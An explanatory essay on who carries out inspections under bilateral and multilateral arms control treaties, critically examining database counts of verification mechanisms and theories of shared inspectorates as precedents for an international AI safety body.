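# International inspectors in multilateral arms control and the design of an international AI safety body

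## Who can inspect under an arms control agreement

An arms control agreement is a treaty in which states accept limits on their weapons or military activities. Some are bilateral (between two states), like the missile treaties of the United States and the Soviet Union. Others are multilateral and bind three or more states, sometimes nearly every state in the world. A state that complies runs a risk if another cheats, so many agreements provide for verification. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties are complying.

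Inspectors under some arms control treaties are officials of the other party, who may be soldiers of a rival power. Under other treaties, they are staff of an international organisation. Which arrangement states choose, and why, is an old question in arms control. It has come up again because governments are now discussing an international body for advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

### What verification is for

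Verification has three purposes: to detect violations, to deter them, and to let states that comply demonstrate it.

Detection is never perfect in practice, and it does not have to be. UNIDIR proposes that a system should have a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation early enough for the other parties to act. Deterrence requires less, because a government that plans to cheat cannot know which of its steps will expose it, or when. It fails against a government that does not mind being caught. Chayes (2006), in *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, pairs deterring would-be violators with reassuring states that comply. Reassurance can be misleading, however, and UNIDIR warns that a violator may occasionally use inspections to appear compliant.

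The usual sequence starts with a declaration, a state's formal report of the items, sites or activities that the agreement covers. Monitoring means collecting information by satellite, sensor, camera or human observer. Inspectors visit sites and compare what they see with the declaration. This process leads to a finding, and a bad finding may lead to a response, ranging from a request for clarification to sanctions. Real treaties skip steps or run several at once.

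The declaration matters because it can make violations easier to prove. In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range. The treaty required each side to list the missiles and launchers it held on 1 November 1987, name the sites where it kept them, and update the list every six months (Reagan Library, 1987). Inspectors then had 60 days to visit the sites and count the missiles and launchers. A banned missile anywhere outside the listed sites was a violation in itself, so nobody had to prove what its owner intended to do with it.

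States can do much of their monitoring without anyone's permission, using their own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, known as national technical means. Two US-Soviet agreements of 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the first Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT I), relied entirely on these means for verification. To assist this monitoring, the parties promised only not to interfere with each other's equipment or hide things from it. The INF Treaty went further by allowing either side, for up to three years, to request that the other open the roofs of the shelters at a base for longer-range mobile missiles and leave the missiles in plain view.

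Few states own much such equipment, which may be why the clauses protecting it appear mostly in treaties between the two superpowers. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) analyse a treaty database at Uppsala University and report that all ten non-interference clauses in it are bilateral. However, UNIDIR describes the same standard clause in the 1990 Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty, which 22 states signed, so the database must either omit that clause or classify it differently.

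A routine inspection is a planned or regularly recurring visit by inspectors to check a declaration, and it does not imply an accusation. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit that one party requests because it suspects another of a violation. Because the request amounts to an accusation, treaties set rules for who can stop the inspection. Under what UNIDIR calls a red light procedure, the inspection goes ahead unless a treaty body votes against it. Under a green light procedure, it needs a vote in favour. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, uses a red light procedure that makes inspections hard to block, because three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council would have to vote against the inspection within 12 hours. The CFE Treaty, by contrast, let the accused state refuse if it gave reasonable assurances that the site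 held nothing the treaty limited.

No state wants inspectors to see everything, so rules known as managed access let the inspected side shield secrets while the inspectors still get an answer. Staff may cover equipment, switch off computers, or open only part of a site, sometimes a part chosen at random. Limiting what an instrument can detect also protects secrets. The INF Treaty allowed X-rays of missile canisters at a resolution that showed which type of missile was inside but not its design.

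### Three kinds of inspector

In party-on-party inspection, officials of one treaty party inspect another party. One example was at Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city of 100,000 people near the Urals. The missile plant there had assembled the SS-20, which the INF Treaty banned, and was going to keep assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official American history, the main differences were that the SS-25 had a third stage and a second stage 20 centimetres longer than the SS-20's.

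No satellite could measure that through a closed canister. The negotiators agreed to let the United States keep up to 30 inspectors at the plant, day and night, for up to 13 years. The inspectors could not enter the plant. They watched the gates and patrolled the 4.7-kilometre perimeter in pairs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. They could weigh, measure and scan any railcar large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile, and eight times a year they could pick a canister and look inside.

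The United States was not making a missile that resembled a banned one, but for reciprocity it opened Hercules Plant Number 1 at Magna, Utah, which had produced rocket motors for the banned Pershing II. Soviet officers there at first used a tape measure and a fixed measuring rod to inspect a plant where 400 to 500 vehicles came and went each week.

Neither team pretended to be neutral. Colonel Connell, one of the American commanders at Votkinsk, told a reporter that he was "paid to be skeptical". The arrangement stayed civil because it was symmetrical. According to the Federation of American Scientists history, Soviet officials at Votkinsk often raised the treatment of their own inspectors in Utah, and the American commanders, when back in Washington, often flew to Magna to hear about it first-hand. The United States used a national agency, the On-Site Inspection Agency, both to send out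 inspectors and to escort foreign ones. According to an early tally by the Federation of American Scientists, the agency carried out 452 inspections, in addition to the permanent watch at Votkinsk, and escorted 270 foreign teams.

Even this two-party arrangement involved other countries. According to *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, a history of how the treaty worked in practice, legal responsibility lay exclusively with the two superpowers. But many of their missiles were based in allied countries, and on-site inspection there required the allies' consent.

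A treaty-established inspectorate is a body created by the agreement it verifies. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which is based in The Hague. The OPCW's inspectors, who number roughly 100 according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, are international civil servants and do not answer to their home governments. Each can stay for at most seven years, but their division is permanent. The International Peace Institute (2017) credits this division, which already has staff and funding, for the OPCW's ability to send out an investigation of alleged chemical weapons use in under 24 hours.

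A delegated inspectorate is an existing organisation that states give the task of verifying a separate agreement. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957, 11 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which it checks that states without nuclear weapons keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. States that delegate do not have to build a new organisation, but the one they choose has other work, as the IAEA does in giving its members technical assistance.

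The staff of both kinds of organisation are international inspectors, but some definitions of verification exclude them. The US Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes verification as the process by which one country assesses whether another is complying. This definition covers the inspections at Votkinsk but not those by the OPCW. International inspectors also do not eliminate mistrust. Chayes, a former Under Secretary of the US Air Force, observed that reliance on an outside organisation had given the parties something new to distrust, namely its objectivity and competence.

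### Who finds the facts, who judges and who responds

Establishing facts, judging compliance and responding to violations are separate tasks, and a treaty can assign them to different actors. An inspector at Votkinsk, for example, could establish that a railcar held an object of a certain length, but that did not settle whether the Soviet Union was keeping the treaty or what to do if it was not.

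| Agreement | Who gathers the facts | Who judges compliance | Who can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Each party's inspectors and national technical means | Each party for itself, after talks in a joint commission | The other party, up to withdrawal |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | OPCW inspectors | The Executive Council, made up of member states | The Council, the conference of all parties, the United Nations |
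| Non-Proliferation Treaty | IAEA inspectors | The IAEA Board of Governors, made up of member states | The Board, the UN Security Council |

Under the INF Treaty, the two parties handled inspection, disputes and enforcement themselves. They took disputes to a Special Verification Commission, which had no third member to break a tie. A party's last resort was to withdraw on six months' notice. The right to inspect expired in 2001, leaving only national technical means for verification. The United States gathered the evidence of Russian violations, judged it and chose the response itself. *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, records that the United States raised concerns about violations from at least 2013 and formally withdrew in 2019.

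The chemical and nuclear treaties separate fact-finding from decisions about violations. After a challenge inspection, the OPCW team reports its factual findings and how much access and cooperation it received. The Executive Council then considers whether any violation has occurred. The Council and the IAEA Board are policy organs, bodies of member states that decide what follows from inspectors' findings. Delegation, the transfer of a task or decision from states to an organisation, is therefore only partial. States delegated the fact-finding but kept the power to decide on violations and penalties, which they now exercise together.

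The Security Council does not always act on a finding referred to it. Allegations that North Korea was breaking the NPT and its agreement with the IAEA reached the Council in 1993, but according to UNIDIR, the Council ultimately did not act on them. States dealt with the matter in a separate arrangement, which they then assigned the IAEA to verify as well.

### The claim about multilateral agreements

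A common view is that the number of parties largely determines who inspects. *Verification and implementation*, a teaching unit from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, says that opponents verify each other's compliance with bilateral agreements, while multilateral agreements often need more complex institutions. Chayes likewise thought that an external organisation was likely to take over verification as agreements became multilateral.

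Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that 47.4% of the multilateral verification mechanisms in their data use international inspectors, compared with 4.9% of the bilateral ones. International inspectors are therefore much more common in multilateral mechanisms, though slightly more than half of those mechanisms do not use them. A verification mechanism is one provision by which someone other than the inspected state checks compliance, and a treaty can have several. The INF Treaty, for example, provided for an initial count of missiles, short-notice visits, inspections of missile destruction and permanent monitoring at two plants.

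Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude from this record that a multilateral AI treaty requires its own inspectorate. Governments have started to ask for steps in that direction. In September 2026, Finland and Norway led a call for states to explore an international institution that could set standards for the most advanced AI models and "enable verification", according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Leaders and senior officials from Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and more than a dozen other countries endorsed it. At a conference in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states for a framework on AI risk within a year, with "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*.

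The United Nations does not yet have an international AI body, meaning an organisation that would monitor or verify limits or safety duties on advanced AI across countries. Such a body might, for instance, check how much compute a developer uses, meaning the chips and processing that train and run AI models. The General Assembly decided in 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and a forum for governments, but the United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly Decision to Establish New Mechanisms Promoting International Cooperation* describes assessments and discussion, with no inspections.

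Designers of an international AI safety body could hire inspectors, borrow them from an existing organisation, or leave the few states with the largest AI programmes to inspect one another. Arms control is their closest precedent. If treaties among many states turned to international inspectors for reasons that also hold for AI, the OPCW and the IAEA are sensible places to start. The 47.4% figure is a much weaker guide if those reasons were specific to the weapons or the politics of the time.

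## Counts from databases of treaty provisions

The 47.4% figure comes from a database by the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament (AMC) at Uppsala University in Sweden. The AMC released the first version in June 2024 and an extended one in June 2025. The database covers arms control agreements since 1817, according to the AMC's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. *Signed but Not Sealed*, by Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues, reports that the second version contains 128 agreements in six linked datasets. One dataset splits each agreement's verification clauses into separate mechanisms and records who inspects, for what purpose and with how much access.

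In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre ran an online research sprint on arms control and AI governance. About 60 people, including arms control professionals and graduate students, formed more than 20 teams and had two days to work, according to the centre's *AMC Data*. Two of the teams counted inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues produced the 47.4% and 4.9% figures, and Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues published the breakdown behind those figures in *Who Watches?*. Both teams used the same rows of the same dataset, so their agreement confirms the arithmetic but is not independent evidence.

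### The table behind the percentages

Chennery and colleagues count 99 mechanisms, 61 of them in bilateral agreements. In 58 of those 61, the parties inspect each other. The remaining 38 are in multilateral agreements. The paper reports that the parties inspect each other in 53% of these, while 26% use treaty-established inspectorates and 21% use delegated inspectorates. These percentages imply counts of 20, 10 and 8.

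| Who inspects | Bilateral mechanisms | Multilateral mechanisms | All mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials of another party | 58 (95.1%) | 20 (52.6%) | 78 (78.8%) |
| International inspectors | 3 (4.9%) | 18 (47.4%), of which 10 treaty-established and 8 delegated | 21 (21.2%) |
| Total | 61 | 38 | 99 |

The share of international inspectors is 18/38 in multilateral mechanisms and 3/61 in bilateral ones. The first share is 9.6 times the second, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues round to ten.

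Party-on-party inspection is still the largest multilateral category, with 20 mechanisms. That is twice as many as treaty-established inspectorates and two more than both kinds of international inspectorate combined. If the coders had classified one of those 20 as international inspection instead, the two totals would be equal at 19.

The table is also more informative about bilateral agreements than about multilateral ones. A guess that the parties to a bilateral mechanism inspect each other would be right 19 times out of 20, while a guess about who inspects under a multilateral mechanism would be right only about half the time. Although 18 of the 21 mechanisms with international inspectors are multilateral, knowing that an agreement is multilateral is a poor guide to whether it uses international inspectors.

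Chennery and colleagues call the number of parties the dominant predictor of who inspects, but their table cannot show that because it compares no other explanatory variables. Two-party agreements differ from the rest in other ways, including who signs them. Moheb (2021), in *21st Century Trust Issues*, an undergraduate thesis at the University of California, San Diego, notes that most bilateral arms control agreements are between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia. The 95% may therefore reflect the circumstances of one pair of rivals, both able to pay for their own inspectors and satellites, as much as a general feature of bilateral agreements. The data contain few other pairs that could help distinguish between these explanations.

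### Where the two kinds of inspector differ

The coders also recorded the purpose of each mechanism, such as checking an initial declaration, checking an update, confirming that a task is complete, or answering a challenge. Thirteen mechanisms deal with challenges. They include nine of the 21 mechanisms with international inspectors (43%) but only four of the 78 party-on-party mechanisms (5%).

Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that an institution's credibility matters most when one state accuses another. That may be right, but the INF Treaty also gave each side short-notice visits that did not require an accusation. A state with such visits has less need for a separate right of challenge, so the superpowers may have obtained equivalent access through them. The count also covers rights written into treaties, regardless of how often states use them, so a right that no state ever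 invokes counts as much as one used every month.

International inspectors use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals that report from a site without anyone present, at eight to nine times the rate of treaty parties inspecting each other, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Their examples are the IAEA's cameras at declared nuclear facilities and the 337-facility network that monitors for nuclear tests. It is believable that international inspectors use remote monitoring more, since a permanent organisation can spread the cost of equipment over many years and many states. The size of the difference is much less certain. If the rate is per mechanism, a ratio of at least eight is possible only if nine or fewer of the 78 party-on-party mechanisms include remote monitoring. With numbers that low, a few coding decisions can change the ratio a great deal. For example, if seven of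 the 21 international mechanisms include remote monitoring, the ratio is 8.7 when three party-on-party mechanisms do and 6.5 when four do.

International inspectors also more often have the right to inspect a whole area, while party-on-party mechanisms, like the one at Votkinsk, concentrate on examining particular items closely.

In the data, both the ten non-interference clauses and the seven clauses that prohibit concealment by states from national technical means appear only in bilateral treaties. States may still watch each other under multilateral treaties without such clauses. Koremenos and Raustiala (2010), in *Information & International Agreements*, point out that most treaty texts do not mention states' own satellites and sensors, so any count of treaty provisions will understate how much states monitor each other themselves.

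The mechanisms, which date from 1959 to 2015, vary less over time than between bilateral and multilateral agreements. International inspectors appear mainly in multilateral agreements from the 1960s onward, but party-on-party inspection is the most common arrangement in every period, so there is no sign of a general shift from party-on-party to international inspection.

### Mechanisms are not treaties

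The 99 mechanisms come from about 30 agreements, an average of roughly three each. Some agreements must have many more, and those have a large influence on the percentages.

If one multilateral treaty had ten party-on-party mechanisms, removing it would raise the share of multilateral mechanisms with international inspectors from 47% to 64% (18 of 28). If those ten mechanisms had international inspectors instead, removing the treaty would lower the share to 29% (8 of 28). A single treaty could therefore change whether most multilateral mechanisms have international inspectors. The contrast with bilateral agreements is less sensitive to such a removal, because even 29% is almost six times the bilateral share.

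The count of mechanisms also says very little about the number of treaties that use international inspectors. The same 38 multilateral mechanisms could come from very different sets of treaties:

- Two treaties have ten party-on-party mechanisms each, and nine treaties have two mechanisms each with international inspectors. Then nine of 11 treaties (82%) use international inspectors.
- Ten treaties have two party-on-party mechanisms each, and two treaties have nine mechanisms each with international inspectors. Then two of 12 treaties (17%) use them.

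Counting mechanisms gives exactly 47.4% for both sets. Negotiators design one treaty at a time, so the treaty-level figure is the one that matters for a new agreement. Anyone with the dataset could calculate it by counting each agreement once, with a third category for agreements that use both kinds of inspector.

Mechanisms within one treaty are also not independent, so ten of them may reflect a single decision. Once the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention had created the OPCW, they were very unlikely to assign the next type of inspection to a different body.

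Survey statisticians have a standard correction for correlation within groups. If n observations come in groups of average size m, and observations in the same group have a correlation of ρ, together they carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent observations. If mechanisms in the same agreement are completely correlated, the 99 mechanisms carry only as much information as one independent observation per agreement. If the correlation is 0.5, which is a guess and probably a low one, the 38 multilateral mechanisms carry about as much information as 18 independent ones.

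Even 38 independent observations would be too few to show whether the true figure is above or below half. The 95% margin around 18 out of 38 runs from about 32% to 63%, and with 18 effective observations it runs from about 24% to 70%. The database aims to cover all arms control agreements and is not a random sample. The margins are therefore only a rough guide to how much chance could have affected the result, but they are still a good reason to read 47.4% as "around half".

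The number of mechanisms counted also depends heavily on how a treaty is drafted. If one negotiating team wrote a single broad article on inspections and another wrote five narrow ones, the second treaty would look more thoroughly verified. Sánchez García and colleagues use the number of mechanisms as a stand-in for how intrusive a treaty's verification is, which is convenient but open to this objection.

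The number of mechanisms also doesn't track the amount of inspecting. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The early tally of American inspections under the INF Treaty was 452. A count weighted by visits would probably put international inspectors far ahead, but it would mostly measure the IAEA's activity.

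### What the database counts as verification

Chennery and colleagues report studying 31 agreements, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues report 33. One team may have counted a protocol or side agreement separately from its parent treaty. The difference does not affect the shares, since both teams report 99 mechanisms and matching percentages. It would matter for a treaty-level count, where two agreements out of 33 are 6%.

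The definition of the category, which the dataset calls "verified compliance", is a bigger concern. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues), another product of the sprint, defines this as an arrangement in which an independent body has access rights and can confirm what states report. Taken literally, this definition would exclude all 78 party-on-party mechanisms and leave only the 21 with international inspectors, whose share would necessarily be 100%.

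Tefera and colleagues do not apply the definition literally. "Independent" seems to mean only "someone other than the state under inspection". They name the SALT, INF and START agreements as examples, and in all of these the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other. SALT I had no inspectors at all. The table by Chennery and colleagues also shows that the dataset includes inspection by a rival party.

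That leaves the lower boundary of the category unclear, in particular whether a treaty that states check only by satellite is counted as having its own mechanism. Any effect on the bilateral figure is probably small. If ten of the 58 bilateral party-on-party mechanisms were really clauses about satellites, dropping them would raise the share of international inspectors from 4.9% to 5.9%.

The multilateral figure is more sensitive to what counts as an outside body. *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026), which scores the intensity of verification, also covers 31 agreements, including the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention has no inspectorate, and its parties never agreed on a verification protocol. A party that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. If the database counts this as verification by an existing body, one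 of the eight delegated mechanisms has no inspectors, and excluding it lowers the multilateral share to 17 of 37, or 46%. The change is small, but a few cases like it would considerably widen the lead of party-on-party inspection.

The centre published *The Agreement Datasets Code Book & List of Variables* in 2024. Anyone relying on the 47.4% figure would need to check the code book for the definition of verified compliance, the rule for splitting a treaty into mechanisms, and the test for an outside body. These rules may have changed since, because the 2025 release added agreements and new data formats.

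The data also go out of date as states ratify treaties after the dataset closes. Sánchez García and colleagues report that 33 states in the database had signed the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty without ratifying it, while current UN records show 25. Inspection clauses change much less often than membership, so the inspector counts should stay accurate for longer.

### The agreements that drop out

Only agreements with verification can contribute to the 99 mechanisms, and most arms control agreements lack it. Tefera and colleagues sort the 128 agreements in the database into four levels of oversight. The highest is verified compliance, which covers 31 or 33 agreements, only about a quarter of the database. Next is self-reporting that nobody checks, followed by consultation, where parties can raise concerns but have no binding procedure. The lowest level is no oversight, which describes nearly 40%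 of the agreements, or about 50.

The 47.4% is therefore a share of the multilateral verification that states agreed on. When states want a treaty but cannot agree on inspectors, they may sign it without any, and the calculation then excludes it. The Biological Weapons Convention came close to having its own inspectorate, but in 2001 major powers blocked the protocol that would have created one, as Tefera and colleagues recount. The inspector table does not include that refusal. If states often reject international inspectors in this way, the 47.4% overstates their willingness to accept them.

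Going by the published numbers, at most 21 of the 128 agreements in the database (16%) have international inspectors, since each of the 21 mechanisms with such inspectors belongs to one agreement. The true figure is almost certainly lower, because the OPCW alone carries out several types of inspection under one treaty.

The remaining agreements also cluster in time. Tefera and colleagues count 17 new agreements with verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. More than half of the agreements behind the inspector counts date from that first decade, which began as the Cold War was ending. Governments were then unusually willing to let foreigners into military and industrial sites, so the same number of parties may produce a different result today.

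### A random sample of treaties

Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, drew 234 agreements at random from the United Nations Treaty Series, where states register their treaties, rather than collecting every treaty on one subject. The agreements cover economics, the environment, human rights and security. The project, described in *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009), treats each agreement as one observation, so a single treaty cannot contribute ten. One group of coders classified the problem that each agreement addressed, and a separate group answered more than 500 questions about its design, so that knowing the problem would not influence those answers.

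Her results look much more favourable to international organisations. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of her 2016 book on the project, reports that 63% of disarmament agreements formally involve an intergovernmental organisation in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. *Monitoring provisions*, a later chapter (Koremenos 2016), adds that 89% of disarmament agreements call for some system of monitoring, against 60% of the whole sample. So about 71% of the disarmament agreements with monitoring (63 divided by 89) give an intergovernmental organisation a formal role in it.

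Monitoring is a much looser category than inspection, however. Koremenos and Raustiala define monitoring provisions as those requiring someone to gather and report information about how states are performing, and self-reporting can meet that definition. If a treaty required each government to send an annual report to a secretariat, which only filed it and circulated copies, an organisation would be formally involved in monitoring without inspecting anything. The AMC count would include no mechanisms from that treaty, because nobody would be checking the reports.

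The gap between the two results suggests that such cases are common. At most 16% of the agreements in the AMC database have international inspectors, while 63% of Koremenos's disarmament agreements involve an organisation in monitoring. Part of the gap must come from the samples. The AMC list goes back to 1817, long before the United Nations existed, and includes political deals such as the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, whereas Koremenos's sample contains only registered treaties. These differences probably don't explain the whole fourfold gap.

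Her 63% figure also combines bilateral and multilateral agreements, so it does not directly test the claim that the number of parties determines who inspects. If bilateral agreements rarely involve an organisation, the share among multilateral ones must be above 63%. For instance, if a quarter of her disarmament agreements were bilateral and none of those involved an organisation, the multilateral share would be 84%. It is therefore quite possible that international organisations have some role in most multilateral disarmament agreements, while their inspectors appear in far fewer.

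The sample of disarmament treaties may be very small, because disarmament is only one part of one of the four subject areas. The smallest group that could produce both of her percentages has 19 agreements, of which 17 call for monitoring and 12 involve an organisation. In a group that small, one treaty more or fewer would change either percentage by about five points. Random selection guards against picking convenient examples, but percentages based on so few treaties would still be imprecise.

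### Two other lists of agreements

Moheb's thesis provides a minor check that uses the agreement as its unit of analysis. She listed 45 arms control agreements from 1925 to 2010, 15 of them bilateral. For each, she recorded which of five verification methods it used and whether it had a third party, meaning an outside body that helped oversee the agreement after signature.

Agreements with a third party were 35 percentage points more likely to provide for on-site inspections that a state can refuse. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018), but Moheb ran a series of such tests on only 45 cases, so one or two significant results could have arisen by chance. Her third parties also include commissions that do not inspect, such as the committees that coordinated work under the CFE Treaty, where officials of the member states carried out the inspections. Her result therefore links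 third parties with inspections but does not show that the third parties carried them out.

Her list is more useful on national technical means, where it supports the AMC pattern with separate data. Each additional party lowered the chance that an agreement mentioned such means by about 0.22 percentage points, or about 22 points per 100 parties. This result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

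*The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, Kreps's dataset on Harvard Dataverse, lists every arms control agreement proposed since 1945, with dates of signature and entry into force for those that got that far. It might help with studying agreements that never came about. The AMC database and Koremenos's sample include only agreements that states concluded, so neither can show how often negotiations collapsed over inspectors.

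*The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* (2018), an article with the same title as the dataset, examines how legally demanding states make their nuclear agreements. Fear of cheating gives states a reason to make an agreement demanding, but a demanding agreement also constrains them. This is related to the question of who inspects, because handing tasks to an organisation is one of the usual measures of how legalised an agreement is, but the two questions are not the same. The dataset gives dates but not inspectors. Someone would first have to go through the failed proposals and record who was supposed to inspect, then compare them with the treaties that states signed.

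## Why many states might share one inspectorate

Political scientists have given several reasons why states that want to check on one another might leave the job to someone else. The simplest is that a shared inspectorate reduces the number of inspecting relationships. If each of n states inspects all the others, there are n(n − 1) relationships, counting each direction separately. That means 2 for two states, 90 for ten, and 37,056 for the 193 members of the United Nations. A shared inspectorate, whether established by treaty or delegated, needs only n, one with each state.

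With two states, a shared inspectorate involves as many inspecting relationships as bilateral inspection does, but it also has costs of its own, such as a headquarters and a training programme. Suppose each inspecting relationship costs c a year and the organisation itself costs F. Sharing is cheaper when F + cn is less than cn(n − 1), which simplifies to F/c < n(n − 2). With two states the right-hand side is zero, so sharing can never save money. With three states it is 3, with ten it is 80, and with 193 it is 36,863. On cost alone, bilateral treaties should never use international inspectors and very large treaties nearly always should. The 4.9% figure for bilateral mechanisms fits this well, but the 47.4% for multilateral ones is lower than would be expected from cost alone.

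If each of n states inspected all the others, there would be n(n − 1) inspection relationships, but this is an upper limit. Most states have nothing to inspect under most arms control treaties, and few can afford to inspect others. If only ten of 193 parties have the weapon, and five of those ten can pay for inspectors, the number of relationships falls from 37,056 to 45. Allies can also divide the work. In a treaty between two alliances whose members share what they learn, one team from the other side can inspect each state, so there are only n relationships, the same as with a shared inspectorate. The CFE Treaty, which NATO and the Warsaw Pact negotiated, came close to this.

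### Violations that nobody notices

Koremenos argues more generally in *(Re)discovering the continent* that large groups of states will often find a central body cheaper than many bilateral exchanges. She also gives two reasons for delegation that do not depend on the number of parties: the incentive to cheat, and uncertainty about behaviour, which means that states cannot easily tell whether their partners are keeping the agreement.

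Koremenos and Raustiala expect the temptation to cheat and the difficulty of seeing it to matter most in combination. When states agree on a technical standard, none of them gains by departing from it, so it hardly matters whether they can watch each other. But a state that secretly broke a weapons ban could gain a great deal. Where cheating is both tempting and hard to see, they predict strong monitoring by a body other than the parties. They make a weaker prediction about the number of parties. Having more parties should make some kind of monitoring more likely, but that could be just self-reporting.

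The INF Treaty fits this theory poorly. Both superpowers had reasons to cheat, and mobile missiles were hard to track, yet each sent its own inspectors. These conditions explain why the treaty had such elaborate inspections but not who carried them out. The theory is also hard to test, because variables such as "uncertainty about behaviour" have no ready measure. The political scientist John Duffield complained in 2003 that the framework offered no guidance on measuring its variables, and Koremenos's coders later had to judge them treaty by treaty.

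Koremenos and Raustiala also relate the form of monitoring to how visible violations are. Anyone can detect a nuclear test above ground, so states can watch for those themselves. An importing firm knows when a government puts undue regulatory hurdles in its way, and it can raise the alarm. But somebody has to search regularly for a secret chemical weapons plant, as police on patrol look for crime. Their definition of a patrol includes patrols by member states, however, so this too leaves open who should do the searching.

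Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, asks whether the victims of a violation can detect it themselves, and whether their own government wants to protect them. In trade, both are usually true. Firms notice foreign barriers and complain to their governments, which bring cases to the World Trade Organization. The organization therefore has little need for inspectors. Victims of human rights abuses know what has happened to them, but their own government is responsible, so campaign groups do much of the reporting.

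In arms control the potential victims are other states, which have a strong interest in good monitoring. However, a hidden weapons programme does not affect them until its owner tests or uses the weapon. Dai concludes that states must therefore either monitor each other or pay a treaty organisation to do it, and that the organisation is more efficient when many states are involved. Her theory explains well why arms control needs inspectors and trade does not, but it relies on the cost argument to explain the choice between kinds of inspector.

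Dai also notes that every party benefits from a shared inspectorate, so each is tempted to let the others pay for it. This problem can be solved if a few states value the information enough to pay the full cost if necessary, and Dai thinks this was true of the NPT. The states rich enough to do this are often the ones that could most easily manage without the inspectorate.

### Evidence that others will believe

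*Trust but Verify* (Abbott, 1993) distinguishes two ways arms control treaties produce information. In verification, each party uses its own resources to find out what the others are doing, while in assurance, each party gathers and provides information about itself. Assurance takes less work, because a government already knows where its missiles are, but the other parties may not believe what it reports. They may also doubt a rival's accusations, since the rival may have its own reasons for making them.

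The argument for a neutral collector of information is stronger when many governments have to be convinced. When the United States concluded that Russia was violating the INF Treaty, it could withdraw without persuading anyone else. But a state that wants dozens of governments to impose sanctions has to persuade them all, and most of them cannot check its evidence.

Ifft, a former deputy director of the American On-Site Inspection Agency, concludes in *Witness for the Prosecution* that most of the world will find the conclusions of respected international bodies more credible than those of any single country. Ifft's example is Iraq. Before the 2003 invasion, the United States promised UN inspectors information that would incriminate Iraq but failed to provide it, and no weapons of mass destruction turned up afterwards. Chayes observes that the UN team was more accurate than American intelligence.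 The case shows why other governments might not accept a powerful state's word, though one case cannot show that international inspectors are generally more accurate.

Most states also lack the means to collect evidence. Ifft asks how Bolivia, for example, could make an informed decision about the technical details of Iran's alleged activities. Many smaller states therefore rely on a treaty's inspectorate or executive council. During the negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, some complained that American satellites and sensors gave the United States an unfair advantage. The treaty's data centre in Vienna is meant to reduce this gap by helping member states analyse monitoring data, free for reasonable requests. Without a shared inspectorate, a state with no satellites would usually have to trust a larger power.

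### Inspections that reveal too much

Inspectors may learn more than whether a state is cheating. When they visit a military base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles, they can also learn how best to attack it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the trade-off between transparency and security. An agreement must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

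In their model, one state might arm in secret while a rival watches it. The secret effort costs k per period and succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the rival detects it with probability τ. G is how much more the cheat gains from success than from punishment, S is what the two sides together save by having an agreement, and δ is a discount on future payoffs. An agreement without inspections can deter cheating if:

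δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the expected gain from cheating. The left-hand side is the most the cheater can expect to lose, because the agreement ends either when the rival detects the effort or when the new weapon becomes known.

Suppose S is 5, G is 30, k is 0.5 and δ is 0.99. If the secret effort has a 5% chance of success in each period, the rival needs a detection probability of at least 16%, which rises to 44% if the chance of success is 10%. Weapons that a state can build quickly therefore require much closer monitoring.

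If satellites and spies are likely enough to detect cheating, an agreement needs no inspectors. Otherwise the state has to give inspectors access, which makes detection more likely but also exposes secrets. If deterring cheating requires more access than the state can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

Coe and Vaynman find this pattern between the world wars. The great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and was nearly impossible to hide. They failed to limit aircraft, partly because civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making military planes. Inspectors could have checked, but Britain feared they would reveal how low its military stocks were. It was particularly worried about France, a friendly country it had promised to defend against Germany. The trade-off can therefore affect friends as well as rivals.

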